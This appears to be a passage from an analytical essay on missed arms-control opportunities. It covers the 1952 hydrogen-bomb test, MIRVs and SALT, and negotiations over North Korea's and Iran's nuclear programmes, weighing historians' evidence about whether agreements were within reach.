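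A simplified version of their condition shows how much inspection is needed to deter cheating. Suppose a state loses 2 points a year by running a secret weapons programme. The programme has a 10% chance of success each year, and success is worth 200 points more than being caught. Cheating is then worth 18 points a year (0.1 × 200 − 2). The other side can offer at most 50 points for good behaviour, and withdraws them if inspectors find the programme or if it succeeds. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when inspectors have at least a 29% chance of finding the programme each year, since 50 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.29) is about 18. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, inspectors need a 70% chance of finding it. A state that can safely allow inspections with at most a 50% chance of detection could accept the first arrangement but not the second. Weapons that a state can build quickly, or hide among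 civilian goods, are therefore especially hard to limit.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to what spies could observe. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, whereas factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to military ones. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and in 1932 the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how depleted Britain's stocks of war material were.

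After the Gulf War of 1991, weapons inspections in Iraq raised a similar problem, but the risk was to Saddam Hussein personally. To be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also guarded his life, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

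The INF talks show how such a dispute can end. The missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could easily lose track of, so a ban needed inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, the United States asked for inspections at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round, they proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders decided that their military was hiding its own inefficiency more than protecting any vital secret. Even so, arguments over inspection delayed the treaty after the two sides had agreed on the limits.

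Better satellites or a trusted third party can also help. Coe and Vaynman think satellites made SALT I possible after Johnson's missile freeze failed. A third party could check compliance and keep everything else confidential, but only if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep spies out. The CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, for example.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem arose in some very expensive rivalries, but not that it caused all the spending.

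Opponents at home may matter as much. *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) argues that domestic politics repeatedly kept the United States from achieving more through arms control. John F. Kennedy, for example, wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963, because his military chiefs opposed a full one and he did not think the Senate would approve it without their support. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are so hard to satisfy because states will not accept enough inspection to reassure them. This fits the test ban, where the Soviet Union resisted the on-site inspections that American senators demanded. Their argument is less convincing for multiple-warhead missiles, since a ban on testing them needed no inspectors. Miller attributes the failure to seek that ban partly to opposition from the Pentagon, whose support Nixon and Kissinger thought would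 take too much to win, though Kissinger blamed the Soviets.

### Waiting for the right moment

Negotiation scholar William Zartman argues that parties to a conflict start serious talks only when the moment is ripe. Both must feel trapped in a painful stalemate that they cannot escape by escalating, and both must see some prospect of a negotiated way out. In his account, better proposals achieve little until then.

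Critics object that people recognise a ripe moment only afterwards, by whether the talks succeeded, and the same circular reasoning can spoil the study of policy windows. Zartman answers that ripeness lies in how the parties see their situation, so researchers can look for evidence of it in what leaders say before talks begin. He also treats ripeness as necessary for negotiation but not sufficient for success, so failed talks do not prove that a moment was unripe. His approach removes the circularity if researchers gather the evidence before they know the outcome, but governments cannot use it to predict when the next ripe moment will come. A ripe moment for banning weapons that do not yet exist may come too late, because an arms race seldom hurts the rivals much until they have built the weapons.

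In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that states hostile enough to need meaningful arms limits cannot agree on them, and that they can agree only once relations have improved and the limits matter less. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) restates part of this case. It argues that negotiating does not by itself improve relations between adversaries, and that hostile governments use talks to restrain American weapons while keeping their own options open.

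Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have reached agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad. They cite the INF treaty as a product of tense relations and SALT I as a product of détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s. They argue that adversaries do not need to trust each other, as long as each believes that the other sees some benefit in a deal.

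The INF treaty is a weaker counterexample to Gray's claim than it looks. The talks broke down in late 1983, when relations were very bad, and succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power and began to improve them. SALT I may be a better counterexample, because Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, while Soviet-supplied forces were fighting American allies. Gray's claim is also difficult to test. Signing a treaty is itself a sign of better relations, so anyone who judges hostility by whether states reach agreements will always find that he was right. A fair test would measure hostility before the talks, using other evidence such as military clashes or threats.

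Gray's claim about when states sign, even if correct, does not imply that they should wait for good relations before they start talking. Egel and Vaynman point out that talks often last through changes of leader and political climate. SALT II began in 1972, when détente was near its height, but Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev did not sign the treaty until June 1979. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote.

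## Two cases in which weapons tests overtook arms control

A weapons test can close a policy window in a day, while governments are still deciding whether to negotiate. Two American tests may have done this during the Cold War: the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, and the first flight of American multiple-warhead missiles, in August 1968. The warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). In both cases some American officials and advisers wanted a mutual ban on testing, and historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one.

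### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel, with no clear upper limit. In the autumn of 1949 nobody knew how to build one. On 23 September President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was urging a hydrogen bomb programme on the scale of the wartime atomic one. The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, mostly scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

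All eight members who met at the end of October hoped that nobody would develop the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote an annex proposing that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it and others would probably detect the test. American aircraft had just discovered the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust.

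The physicist Herbert York describes the dispute over unconditional restraint in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Opponents of the bomb argued that the United States could not persuade others to give it up without doing so first. Advocates expected the Soviets to build one sooner or later, which would make the United States a second-class power at best if it had none. Fermi and Rabi's proposal largely avoided this dispute because the United States would hold back only if the Soviet Union did.

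Support for restraint was also unstable. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the leading scientists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, some repeatedly. Fermi endorsed it during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and tried to prevent it in October 1949. Oppenheimer later testified that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 how to make the bomb work.

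Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Their staff never studied a conditional pledge. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they nodded, and he decided to go ahead. The following month the Soviet government formally approved its own programme, which used ideas its physicists had been working on since 1948.

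McGeorge Bundy, who had been John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, returned to the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman was right to reject unilateral restraint, but he also thought nobody had shown Truman the best alternative, a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests large enough for other countries to detect. Both governments could have continued their theoretical work under such a ban. Bundy blamed secrecy, which confined the debate to a few people, and the bitterness between the two camps, which he thought had pushed Oppenheimer into flat opposition. Diplomacy was another obstacle, because the United States had insisted since 1946 on strict international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that anything less binding would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

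The window stayed open after Truman's decision because the design American scientists had in mind in 1950 turned out not to work. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which an atomic explosion compresses the fusion fuel before igniting it. The government then scheduled a full-scale test, code-named Mike, for November 1952.

In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer, its eventual chairman, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested, only as an illustration, that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union made the same promise. Washington would be able to tell whether the Soviets had kept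 their word without inspecting their territory. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that an agreement without inspection would undercut the American argument that inspection had to come first, a position Washington had adopted to make disarmament safe.

By September the panel had turned the idea into a formal paper on postponing the test. The panel argued that a successful test would show Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and spur their government to match it. It also argued that hydrogen bombs might help the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the Western allies had more targets suited to such large weapons and the Soviets could use their smaller stock of nuclear material more effectively. Bush added that it was wrong to hold the test just before a presidential election, since the winner would inherit a more dangerous world without having had any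 say in it.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, told Acheson that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it. He also doubted that the United States would always be able to detect violations from outside. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman apparently never saw the proposal.

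On 1 November 1952 Mike exploded with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT and destroyed the Pacific island it stood on. The device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months to put a usable bomb into the arsenal. The United States tested a more practical design in March 1954. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953 and dropped a true two-stage hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955.

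Proposals to halt testing continued after Mike. The *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) lists three from early 1954, by an American atomic energy commissioner, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru, and John Foster Dulles, by then secretary of state. A halt in 1954 could still have reduced fallout and slowed improvements to the bomb, as supporters of later test-ban treaties also hoped to do, but it could not have prevented the weapon's invention.

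### Whether a thermonuclear test ban was within reach

The ban counts as a missed window only if both governments would have accepted it. Nobody proposed one to the Soviet government, so we can only infer whether it would have agreed. Before Mike, neither country had a working hydrogen bomb, so each would have given up a weapon it was not sure it could build. A ban would also not have required the foreign inspectors the Soviets had always refused. Bundy thought a great opportunity may have been missed, but he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed. He had been the 1952 panel's secretary, so he knew the proposal well but was not a neutral judge of it.

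The Soviet evidence points the other way. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on either way. Sakharov was writing about unilateral restraint, and a mutual ban that Washington could verify might have seemed less foolish to Stalin. But it would also have been less attractive, because it would have preserved a large American lead. In 1952 the United States had several hundred atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union probably had a few dozen. If the panel was right that hydrogen bombs would help the Soviets more, Stalin had a good reason to want them.

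American consent was missing too. Barton Bernstein, the historian who wrote *In Any Light* with Peter Galison, examined the 1952 proposal in the article *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), whose subtitle asks whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the H-bomb. By 1952 the proposal had almost no supporters in Washington. Some of the bomb's earlier opponents had left office and others had changed their minds. Truman would very probably have refused if asked.

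Asking Moscow would have done the United States little military harm. York compared the dates of the later tests and concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still had time to match the Soviet programme. Strauss thought such a delay could have left the country at the Soviets' mercy. Bundy found York's technical argument persuasive but did not think any president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to get ahead.

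York also thought the Soviets would have taken much longer to build a two-stage bomb without Mike, because the test gave them a reason to look for a better design and its fallout may have contained clues. In a 1990 article on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews went further, arguing that debris from Mike may have revealed that the fuel had been strongly compressed. They found that British scientists had learned the same secret from Soviet debris in 1955. However, Soviet equipment in 1952 was probably not good enough to collect and analyse the necessary debris. Postponing Mike might still have slowed the Soviets by removing that incentive to look for a better design, but their weak detection equipment would also have made it harder for them to check American compliance with a ban.

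There was probably enough time for a simple pledge. The Mike test came three years after Fermi and Rabi's annex and almost six months after Bush's suggestion. The governments would have needed to define which tests the pledge banned, since the United States had already produced small fusion reactions in 1951 and the Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission. A wider agreement would have taken too long. At the May meeting, Nitze said that no arms limits could take effect without a settlement in Korea, and the armistice came only in July 1953.

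The Mike test closed the window for a ban meant to keep the hydrogen bomb from being invented. But if both governments would have refused such a ban beforehand, the test did not prevent an agreement. On present evidence, governments failed to explore the option, but they probably did not miss a window. Better evidence about Stalin's intentions could change that judgement, but only alongside evidence that Truman could have been persuaded.

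### Multiple warheads, 1968–1973

A missile with MIRVs carries a small manoeuvring stage, known as a bus, that changes speed and direction between warhead releases. American engineers developed the technology in the 1960s. MIRVs could overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and adding warheads to a missile was cheaper than building more missiles. In *Making the MIRV* (1975), the political scientist Ted Greenwood found that MIRVs served so many purposes that people in the Pentagon who agreed on little else supported them.

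On 1 July 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would hold talks on strategic arms. On 16 August the United States first flew its two new missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. Four days later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Lyndon Johnson postponed the talks. The talks began under Richard Nixon in November 1969, fifteen months after the first flights.

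American testing continued in the meantime. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who would lead the American delegation to the talks, urged a pause in the tests, and Senator Edward Brooke introduced a resolution calling for a mutual halt. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader version, which asked Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution was not binding, and in June the Air Force began installing Minuteman III missiles, as it had announced before the vote.

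A week after the Senate vote, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) resumed in Vienna. The Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspectors visiting missile sites. The Soviets proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, with no inspectors and no limit on tests.

The American offer would have stopped Soviet testing before it began, while the United States had already been testing for twenty months. Because the offer did not cover production, the Americans could also have built warheads of the tested design and stored them. Soviet leaders also objected to the inspectors, whom they regarded as spies. The Americans objected that the Soviet offer would have let the Soviets catch up by testing, while relying on a production ban that nobody could check without entering factories. By August 1970 the United States had dropped MIRVs from its proposals.

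The SALT I agreements of May 1972 included a five-year freeze on missile launchers that allowed the Soviets more launchers than the Americans. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* describes the lack of any limit on MIRVs as one of SALT I's most serious omissions. But by 1972 MIRVs were helping to make the deal acceptable in Washington, because the United States had fewer missiles but could put more warheads on them. The Soviet Union began flight-testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975.

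### Why tests were easier to check than warheads

A long-range missile test is hard to hide because the missile flies thousands of kilometres, and foreign radars, ships and aircraft can track it and record the radio signals it sends back to its engineers. The movements of the bus between releases are a further sign that the missile carries MIRVs. Commanders will not rely on a new system until it has flown many times, so a cheating state has to escape notice repeatedly. If it needs ten tests and each has only a 30% chance of being recognised, the other side has about a 97% chance of recognising at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This assumes that the tests are independent. A disguise that worked every time would make recognition much less likely.

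Some tests were ambiguous. From August 1968, the Soviet Union tested a large missile, the SS-9, with three warheads. Pentagon officials suspected that the warheads could hit separate targets, but CIA analysts doubted it. The analysts turned out to be right, but a workable ban would probably still have had to cover every missile with more than one warhead, including the simple clusters already on some American submarines.

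Once missiles are in their silos, most of this evidence is gone, and crews can replace a single warhead with three beneath the same nose cone. SALT II negotiators therefore relied on flight tests. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Inspectors did not count the warheads actually on a missile until START.

### Kissinger's regret and START II

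MIRVs increased the advantage of striking first. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy silo, and usually more because some warheads fail. A missile with ten warheads can attack several silos at once. By the early 1980s the 308 largest Soviet missiles could carry about 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each of the 1,054 American silos. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Americans at the time feared a "window of vulnerability".

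Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He admitted to poor analysis but did not say that a ban had been available. In his memoirs five years later, he still blamed the Soviets.

The two countries tried to undo much of the damage in START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993. It would have removed multiple warheads from all land-based missiles, though not from submarines. The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996 and the Russian parliament in April 2000, although the Foreign Policy Research Institute and Eric Edelman, in a 2021 paper for the think tank CSBA, both say it was never ratified. It never entered into force because Russia had made its approval depend on American acceptance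 of related agreements about missile defence, which the Senate never approved. In June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes the treaty's fate to a loss of urgency after the Cold War. That helps explain why approval took seven years, but the dispute over missile defence better explains why the treaty never took effect. By 2014 the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, while Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its own. Inspection had made a limit on MIRVs possible again, but by then such a limit also depended on a bargain over missile defence.

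### Whether a MIRV ban was within reach

The simplest compromise in 1970 would have been to ban testing and deployment, as the Americans proposed, without the inspectors the Soviets refused. Miller reports Smith's conclusion that the United States "had not been willing seriously to negotiate for a MIRV ban". Raymond Garthoff, another member of the American delegation, also thought the White House had not made a serious offer. The Senate's vote for a non-binding resolution suggests that it might have approved a treaty, although senators could support the resolution without giving up any particular weapon.

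Kissinger's defence is stronger than his later regret suggests. The Soviets said little about MIRVs when the talks opened, and the one ban they proposed would have left them free to test. Dropping the demand for inspectors would therefore not have resolved the main disagreement, which was over testing. To accept a test ban, Soviet leaders would have had to stop before their first test and trust the Americans not to deploy a design they had already finished. Soviet missiles were also large enough to carry many warheads, so the Soviets stood to gain a lot from catching up.

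Smith was in a good position to judge whether Washington wanted a ban, but his testimony cannot show that Moscow would have accepted one. The United States might have offered something in return, such as destroying the MIRVs it had already built, but Nixon never found out whether that would have been enough. The chance of agreement in 1970 was therefore real but probably small. Kissinger's admission suggests it was somewhat larger than it would otherwise seem, because better analysis, which Smith and others could have supplied at the time, might have changed his mind.

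Time was short but not obviously too short. A pause in testing could have begun as soon as both governments announced it, and SALT I took only two and a half years. The window closed gradually, because each American flight test made a test ban less useful to the United States and less acceptable to the Soviet Union. Installation of the missiles in June 1970 then made a ban on deployment harder to check and gave the Air Force a working system to defend. These changes could well have put acceptable terms out of reach if such terms existed in 1969, but they made little difference if Moscow was always determined to test.

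The best opportunity probably came before the first flights, when a test ban would have stopped both countries at the same stage. In 1968 the American tests began less than seven weeks after the two governments announced talks, which was far too little time to negotiate a treaty. Johnson could still have postponed the flights and asked Moscow not to begin its own. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, he would then have had to decide whether to keep waiting for talks that had no new date.

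## Efforts to stop North Korea, Iran and China from building the bomb

The superpowers could close a window with one test because they already had the industry to build what they tested. A country making its first nuclear weapon usually needs years, and other governments can try to stop it at several stages. The hardest part is producing the fuel, which can be plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and engineers then separate it from the reactor's spent fuel. They enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the rare kind of uranium atom a bomb needs. Satellites can usually spot a reactor, but a centrifuge plant may be inside an ordinary-looking building.

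### North Korea's plutonium freeze

In 1994 North Korea had one small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, that could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Two larger reactors under construction could have made about 276 kg a year, enough for more than forty. A 1993 US intelligence estimate reportedly gave better-than-even odds that the country already had a bomb. Hecker, Carlin and Serbin (2018), in *A technical and political history of North Korea's nuclear program*, think this was probably wrong, because North Korea had separated a few kilograms of plutonium at most.

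In May 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had already made, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and helped restart talks, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut the reactor, stopped building two others and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stay at the site. The inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, which remained in storage there. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, steps towards normal relations and, with its allies, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb fuel.

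The freeze lasted eight years, but both governments neglected other parts of the agreement. Construction of the power reactors fell far behind schedule, and the United States never took most of the promised steps towards normal relations. North Korea probably continued weapons research away from Yongbyon, and from the late 1990s it secretly bought centrifuge equipment with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

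George W. Bush took office in 2001 with officials who wanted to end the agreement. In October 2002 his envoy James Kelly, under instructions to state the American position and leave, accused North Korea of enriching uranium. The next month Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, sent a message seeking to repair relations, and the White House immediately rejected it. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. By the end of June 2003 it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and separated the plutonium in the stored rods.

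North Korea was pursuing enrichment, and Bush's officials did not want to reward a government that broke its promises. But the Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point* argues that enrichment would have taken a decade to become a real threat, while plutonium could supply a bomb within a few years. By trying to stop enrichment, Washington allowed North Korea to return to plutonium.

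### From the first bomb to the Hanoi summit

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010. On the first visit his hosts let him hold a jar of newly made plutonium. In *Hinge Points* (2023), Hecker and Serbin argue that Washington repeatedly rejected or abandoned limits without weighing what North Korea could then build. *Missed Opportunities With North Korea* (Squassoni, 2023) identifies five of these decisions.

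| American decision | Limit on offer or in force | North Korean programme at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the Agreed Framework, 2002 | Freeze on plutonium | No bombs; 25–30 kg of plutonium in stored fuel | Plutonium separated by mid-2003 |
| Undercut the joint statement, 2005 | Promise to abandon all nuclear weapons | About 25 kg of separated plutonium, with 10–14 kg more on the way | First nuclear test, 2006 |
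| Left the Leap Day deal, 2012 | Pause in tests; inspectors at Yongbyon | Two tests; at least 2,000 centrifuges | Centrifuge hall doubled; third test, 2013 |
| Rejected a test pause, 2015 | Pause in nuclear tests | Three tests | Three more tests, 2016–17 |
| Left the Hanoi summit, 2019 | Closure of Yongbyon | Six tests; fuel for 25–30 bombs at the end of 2017 | Fuel for about 45 bombs by the end of 2020 |

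The joint statement came out of talks that also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Within hours of signing it, the United States backed away from a clause about a future power reactor and announced Treasury measures against a bank in Macau. The measures in effect threatened any bank that dealt with North Korea. On 9 October 2006, North Korea tested its first bomb. The explosion was less than a quarter of the size North Korea had told China to expect, but nobody could now stop the country from becoming a nuclear power.

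Negotiations continued, but there was less left to prevent. In 2007 the Bush administration agreed to a deal that shut down the reactor whose freeze it had ended in 2002. North Korea readmitted inspectors and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008. The deal then failed because the parties could not agree on how to verify North Korea's account of its programme, and Kim's stroke that August probably made his government less interested in reconciliation. Hecker had reported that North Korea could restore the disabled site in less than a year.

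In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. Sigal and von Hippel (2023), reviewing Hecker's *Hinge Points*, point out that bombing the reactor, as Bill Clinton had nearly done, could no longer end the build-up, because North Korea could enrich uranium at sites nobody had found. In the Leap Day deal of February 2012, North Korea agreed to stop enrichment at Yongbyon and let inspectors return in exchange for American food aid. Barack Obama's administration cancelled the deal after North Korea tried to launch a satellite, which Pyongyang claimed the deal allowed.

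By the Hanoi summit in February 2019, North Korea had tested a probable hydrogen bomb and a missile with the range to reach all of the United States. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close Yongbyon in return for relief from the main sanctions. Donald Trump wanted much more and walked out. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, think closing Yongbyon would have been a large gain, even with secret centrifuges elsewhere. They also blame Kim for not letting his officials settle the details beforehand. APLN's *Hecker Summary of Presentation and Discussion* (2019) records that both left and right at home supported Trump, on the grounds that no deal was better than a bad one.

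Hecker and Serbin estimate that North Korea had no bombs in 2000, enough fuel for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. The 2020 figure could be as low as 20 or as high as 60. This growth followed the American decisions, but some of it might have happened whatever Washington did.

### Whether Pyongyang would have given up the bomb

Many American officials believe that North Korea never intended to disarm and used talks to buy time and collect aid, and they have good evidence. North Korea pursued centrifuges during the first freeze and probably expanded that work in 2007 and 2008, while it was disabling equipment at Yongbyon. It also helped Syria build a plutonium reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007.

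Hecker and Serbin accept most of these facts but interpret them differently. In their view, all three Kims pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time, in case either failed, and shifted priority between them as circumstances changed. They think nobody, probably not even Kim Jong Un himself, knows whether he would ever give up his weapons. Squassoni notes that they assume cooperation is possible with the right incentives.

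The disagreement matters more for disarmament than for a freeze, because a government that wants to keep a nuclear option may still accept limits on it. North Korea signed promises to disarm, but nobody has shown what terms would have led it to keep them. The claim that the United States missed a chance at complete disarmament therefore fails on the first question, which is whether acceptable terms existed.

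The United States probably did miss a window to preserve the plutonium freeze in 2002. Both governments had accepted its terms in 1994, and Kim Jong Il's message in November 2002 suggests that he still wanted a deal. The Bush administration did not, but its agreement to a shutdown in 2007 suggests that a better analysis of the risks might have changed its mind earlier. Time was not an obstacle, because the freeze was already in force. Once North Korea had built its first bomb, it was too late for a freeze to prevent it. Even if the freeze had survived, though, the secret centrifuges might have produced a bomb a decade later.

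### Iran's centrifuges and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a centrifuge plant at Natanz. The following May, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran sent Washington a proposal for talks on all the main disputes, including the nuclear programme. The Bush administration did not take it up. It is still unclear whether Iran's supreme leader had approved the proposal, so the proposal is weak evidence that acceptable terms existed.

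Talks with Britain, France and Germany went further. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, and in March 2005 it offered to begin with only 3,000 centrifuges under continuous inspection, though it wanted to add more later. The Europeans, with American support, insisted that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, later wrote that the Europeans should have accepted the offer. Iran resumed enrichment in early 2006, and that April it announced that it had enriched uranium with 164 centrifuges.

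The number of centrifuges largely determines how long a country needs to make fuel for one bomb. If that fuel takes 5,000 units of enrichment work, starting from natural uranium, and each of Iran's early machines does one unit a year, then 164 machines need about 30 years and 3,000 need 20 months. The roughly 19,000 that Iran had installed by 2013 would need about three months if all were running, but only about half were. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens these times.

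By 2013 Western governments had stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment entirely. Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, which by the same calculation put it about a year from having enough fuel for a bomb. For fifteen years it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67%. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The change in terms fits Bas and Coe's model, in which outsiders offer more to a state that is closer to a bomb.

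The window for preventing an Iranian bomb therefore stayed open after the failure in 2005, and an agreement with that aim came ten years later. The failure did close the window for keeping Iran from mastering enrichment. But Iran had never offered to give up enrichment permanently, so there is little evidence that acceptable terms for that policy existed.

### After the American withdrawal

Trump left the agreement in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then broke them one after another, and in April 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%.

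Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to make weapons fuel. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in 1,000 are of the kind a bomb needs. Centrifuges in effect remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach the 90% typical of weapons.

Joe Biden's administration began indirect talks in April 2021 to restore the agreement. Negotiators had a nearly complete text by March 2022, and in August the European Union circulated what it called a final version. Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The talks stalled that September.

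Negotiators may have missed a window in 2022. There was enough time for a deal, but it is unclear whether Iran would have signed without those two concessions. A return to the 2015 terms would also have achieved less than the original deal did, because Iranian engineers had since learned to run better centrifuges. The clearer loss came in 2018, when the United States left the deal while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. In both Iran and North Korea, the United States gave up a working limit negotiators had already secured, so slow talks do not explain the most serious failures.

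Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, while the talks were under way. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later, and UN sanctions returned in September. A second war began on 28 February 2026, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

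The window seemed to reopen in June 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions but did not permanently end them. Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that the dilution would take place in Iran under IAEA supervision and that the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting resumed after 15 days.

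By late November the talks had stalled again. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Iran refused to send the uranium abroad, but the two governments were still exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan. In JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*, Araghchi says Iran's nuclear doctrine has not changed "for now".

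The window for an agreement with Iran has closed and reopened more than once, but on different terms. In 2005 the argument was over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, and by 2015 it was over how much. In 2026 the parties also had to decide what to do with uranium that was already close to weapons grade. The window for preventing an Iranian bomb may still be open, since there is no public evidence that Iran has built one.

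### Attacking before a rival gets the bomb

The window for military action can also close. In 1994 American aircraft could have destroyed most of North Korea's capacity to make bomb fuel by hitting a few known buildings. Later, the United States would have had to find secret centrifuges and risk nuclear retaliation. A government that expects its military options to shrink has a reason to attack early.

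Governments often resist the temptation to attack while they have a temporary advantage. Lebow examined this question in his 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity*, written amid American fears of a "window of vulnerability". Germany, for example, did not attack in 1905, when war with Japan and revolution had crippled Russia, but went to war in 1914, when Russia was much stronger. The United States likewise did not attack the Soviet Union when American nuclear superiority was greatest. Lebow studied historical cases in detail, which can show that an advantage does not make war inevitable but cannot show how often it leads to war.

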